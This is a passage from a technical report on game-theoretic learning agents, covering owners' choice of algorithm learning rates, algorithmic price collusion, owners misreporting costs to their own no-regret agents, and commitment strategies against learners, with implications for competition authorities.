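| 0 (never adjusts) | 1 | 2.18 |
| 0.908 | 1 | 2.52 |
| Unlimited (switches at once) | 1 | 2.07 |
| 0.479 | 0.479 | 4.29 |
| 10 | 10 | −0.51 |

Against a rival with rate 1, a firm does worse by switching at once to the dominant price than by never adjusting. At the equilibrium where both firms have the same rate, they reach the competitive price after about 2.5 units of time, compared with 1.2 if both rates are 1.

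### The owners' problem as a complementarity problem

The owners' choice can be written in the same form as every other game here. The paper does not do this, and the derivation that follows is this report's own. Let $G_i(\gamma) = -\partial V_i/\partial\gamma_i$ be the game map for the owners, and allow a rate of zero. Their first-order conditions are

$$\gamma \ge 0, \qquad G(\gamma) \ge 0, \qquad \gamma_i\,G_i(\gamma) = 0 \ \text{ for } i = 1, 2.$$

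Differentiating $V_1$ splits $G_1$ into the two effects:

$$G_1(\gamma) = r\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\left[F_1(x)\,\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial\gamma_1} - \frac{\partial u_1}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial\gamma_1}\right]dt.$$

The first term, the direct reward for speed, is negative because $F_1 > 0$ and a faster firm 1 has a lower $x_1$ at each moment. In the second term, $\partial u_1/\partial x_2$ is positive because a firm always gains from a higher rival price. Under substitutes, $\partial x_2/\partial\gamma_1$ is positive or zero, so $G_1$ is negative at every pair of rates and the problem has no solution. The single agent with payoff $1 - e^{-x}$ had no equilibrium for the same reason. Under complements, $\partial x_2/\partial\gamma_1$ is negative, so the second term raises $G_1$ and can offset the first.

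Neither firm's rate can be zero in a solution. If firm 1 never adjusts, $F_2$ is constant and positive, and firm 2's owner gains from any increase in speed. The conditions therefore reduce to two equations, $G_1 = G_2 = 0$.

Strong monotonicity never holds for this problem when rates are unlimited. If $G$ were strongly monotone with constant $\mu$, increasing $\gamma_1$ alone would raise $G_1$ by at least $\mu$ per unit, and $V_1$ would eventually fall at least as fast as $-\tfrac12\mu\gamma_1^2$, without limit. But $V_1$ cannot fall without limit, because it is a weighted average of profits that all lie between $-3$ and 9.

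This argument requires only that payoffs are bounded along the path, so it also applies when the underlying game is strongly monotone. Take the two firms that choose output, where $\mu = 1$. Suppose both start at 2.25 units, the output that maximises their joint profit, and firm 2's rate and the discount rate are both 1. Firm 1's discounted profit is 8.44 if it never adjusts and 9.40 if its rate is also 1, and it approaches 9.94 as its rate grows. The gain from each extra unit of speed shrinks towards zero, so the owners' problem is not strongly monotone for any positive $\mu$. Strong monotonicity therefore guarantees a single equilibrium and a known rate of convergence for the agents' problem, but not for the owners' problem.

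Even monotonicity fails in the pricing example. Monotonicity would make $V_1$ concave in $\gamma_1$, so once firm 1's profit started to fall, it would have to keep falling at least as steeply. Instead, the profit peaks at a rate of 0.908 and then levels off at 2.07. Because the game in rates is not concave, one has to check separately that no distant rate gives a higher profit than a solution of the complementarity problem.

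The owners also need much more information than their software, which uses only its own slope. To compute $G_1$, an owner has to know the rival's payoffs, learning rule and starting point.

### What the existence theorem covers

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues do this check for equal rates. Doubling both learning rates and the discount rate runs the same path twice as fast and leaves discounted profit unchanged, so the outcome depends only on the ratio of the two learning rates and on how large $r$ is compared with them. They show that, without discounting, firm 1's total profit above the competitive level has at most one peak as its relative rate varies, and they find the starting point at which that peak falls at equal rates. They then prove that a nearby equal-rate equilibrium still exists when discounting is introduced.

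The theorem requires a low-price firm's loss when its rival switches to the low price to be large enough relative to $\kappa$. The paper's formula requires the ratio to exceed about 3.67, and in the example it is $10/2 = 5$. The theorem then guarantees an equilibrium if both firms start at the same probability just above 0.82, but it doesn't specify how far above. The result for a start at 0.9 relies on the numerical calculation. If firms start close to the competitive price and hardly discount the future, learning faster is profitable even under complements, so slow learning is worthwhile only when it protects a long period of high prices.

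The equilibrium rate is proportional to $r$, so more patient owners choose slower software. If the complementarity weakens slightly while $\kappa$ and the loss from a rival's switch stay fixed, the equilibrium rate rises when the ratio is above about 2.13, as it is here, and falls when it is below. Above 2.13, owners hold back mainly to avoid speeding up the rival, and weaker complementarity reduces that risk. Below it, they hold back mainly to prolong the high prices, and since weaker complementarity means a firm's high price restrains its rival less, the firm has to move even more slowly.

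This analysis covers identical firms that start from the same point and choose the same rate. As with other identical agents, symmetry reduces the unknowns to one. The theorem doesn't establish whether equilibria with unequal rates also exist, and it doesn't cover firms with different costs.

The evidence on unequal choices is numerical and comes from Q-learning, not gradient play. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which two owners each choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor from a grid of 1,000 combinations. It simulates all million pairs, with 40 runs of 40,000 rounds for each. The game had one equilibrium, in which both owners chose the same settings and prices were only slightly above competitive. The pairs of settings that produced the highest joint profits were all unequal, and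 in each of them at least one owner could have gained by changing its settings. The paper concludes that highly collusive prices would need the owners to coordinate on the settings. These owners care about average profit over a long run, whereas early profit counts most in the pricing model, which may explain part of the difference in results.

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) lets each owner pick a pretrained pricing policy and a rule for adapting it during play. When the two firms had equal costs, the paper found equilibria with collusive prices for all three kinds of algorithm tested, including language models. With unequal costs, collusion between Q-learning agents was much weaker. Earlier simulations found that collusion survives unequal costs, but they gave both firms the same settings and did not let either owner choose better ones.

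### Misreporting to one's own agent

An owner can also leave the agent's learning rule alone and give the agent false information. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study owners who each enter their private parameters, such as costs, into a no-regret agent that then plays a repeated game for them. In the games the paper analyses, average play approaches the equilibrium for the declared parameters, while each owner's profit depends on their true parameters.

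In their market example, two firms each have a true unit cost of 1/2, and the price is $1 - X$, where $X$ is total output.

| Declared costs | Outputs | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 each |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 each |

Firm 1's best reply to an honest rival is to declare a cost of 3/8. Its agent then produces more than is profitable at the true cost, but the rival's agent responds by producing less, and firm 1 earns more than it would by being honest. The rival's owner has the same incentive. In the only equilibrium between the owners, shown in the last row, both understate their costs and earn less than if both had been honest. Kolumbus and Nisan show that in two-firm markets of this kind, honesty is an equilibrium only if one firm would produce nothing anyway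 or both have zero costs.

The agents still converge when an owner gives them a false cost. Costs, true or false, affect only the vector $a$ in $F(x) = Mx - a$, so the guaranteed speed stays the same. However, the equilibrium the agents reach suits the owner who misled them.

The damage depends on the game. In two-player games like matching pennies, where each player has two options and their interests are opposed, Kolumbus and Nisan prove that misreporting at equilibrium gives both users the same payoffs as honesty. They also report, from a companion paper, that advertisers gain by misreporting their values to agents in second-price auctions but not in first-price ones, which reverses the usual advice to bidders. Users can also have their agents pay other agents during play, and Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) find in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* that they often gain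 by doing so. In a broad class of games these payments help all the players, but in auctions they can leave the seller with little or no revenue.

Limiting what owners may choose can help when each owner's choice hurts the others. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which two parties pick AI models to bargain for them, and one party can add a tool that looks up market prices. Banning the tool raises their combined payoff at equilibrium from 7.80 to 8.47, but lowers the payoff of the party that loses it from 3.90 to 3.85.

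### Committing first against a learner

The output of 1/4 in the second row is also what firm 1 would choose if it could announce its output first and let the rival respond. Misreporting gives an owner the advantage of moving first without announcing anything. An owner who knows that the rival is a learner can get the same advantage more directly by not learning.

In the earlier market with price $10 - X$ and unit cost 1, if firm 1 fixes its output at 4.5, a rival using gradient play converges to its best response, 2.25. Firm 1 then earns about 10.1, compared with 9 at the Nash equilibrium, and the rival earns about 5.1. If both firms fix their output at 4.5, total output is 9, the price falls to the unit cost and neither makes a profit.

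Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove a general version for two players with finitely many options. A player's Stackelberg value $V$ is the most it can earn by publicly committing to a mixture of options when the opponent best-responds and breaks ties in the player's favour. This is never below the player's payoff at a Nash equilibrium. If none of the learner's options is weakly dominated, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ the player can earn at least $V - \varepsilon$ per round in the long run against any no-regret learner.

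The proof adjusts the committed mixture slightly, so that the response the player wants is better for the learner than any other by some positive margin. Each round in which the learner responds differently then adds at least that margin to its regret. A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the share of such rounds goes to zero.

Deng and colleagues show that the player can't do better than $V$ in a constant-sum game, or when the learner has only two options. The player also can't when the learner has no swap regret, meaning that the learner could not have gained by replacing every use of one option with another. Many popular learning rules don't guarantee this because they mostly play whichever option has the best total payoff so far. In some games, a player can average more than $V$ per round against these rules by first building up a favourable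 history and then exploiting it.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a fixed small loss per round of the best such plan, even if it has full knowledge of the learner's rule and can randomise. In zero-sum games, however, best-responding to the learner's current mixture each round is optimal up to the learner's regret.

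Commitment is also less reliable against a group of learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) constructs a game with two learners in which the committing player gets strictly less than its Stackelberg value, because no-regret learners need not settle at a Nash equilibrium between themselves. This difficulty disappears if the learners' own game is strongly monotone for every fixed action of the committing player, since they then have only one equilibrium to converge to, and the committing player can predict it.

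### The path and the incentives to alter it

A convergence theorem bounds the distance between play and equilibrium. To see what this means for an owner, suppose that play starts at distance $D$ from equilibrium and the distance shrinks like $e^{-ct}$. If payoffs change by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance, the owner's discounted payoff differs from the equilibrium payoff by at most

$$r\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,\ell D e^{-ct}\,dt = \ell D\,\frac{r}{r + c}.$$

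For a fixed learning rule, this bound goes to zero as the owner becomes more patient, which suggests that the path can be ignored. This reasoning fails when owners choose the learning rates, because $c$ is no longer fixed. In the pricing model, the equilibrium rate is proportional to $r$, so $c$ shrinks along with $r$ and the bound doesn't improve. Each firm earns 4.29 at the equal-rate equilibrium for every value of $r$, but the profit at the price the software is certain to reach is $-1$.

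Customers pay the high prices in the meantime. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that competition authorities can't rely on evidence that an algorithm converges to the competitive price, or on a rule that limits software to simple methods. Authorities would also need to examine how the owner set the algorithm's learning speed. If owners can misreport their payoffs to the agents, even the end point needs checking, because the theorem describes the equilibrium for the payoffs the agents received, which may differ from their owners' actual payoffs.
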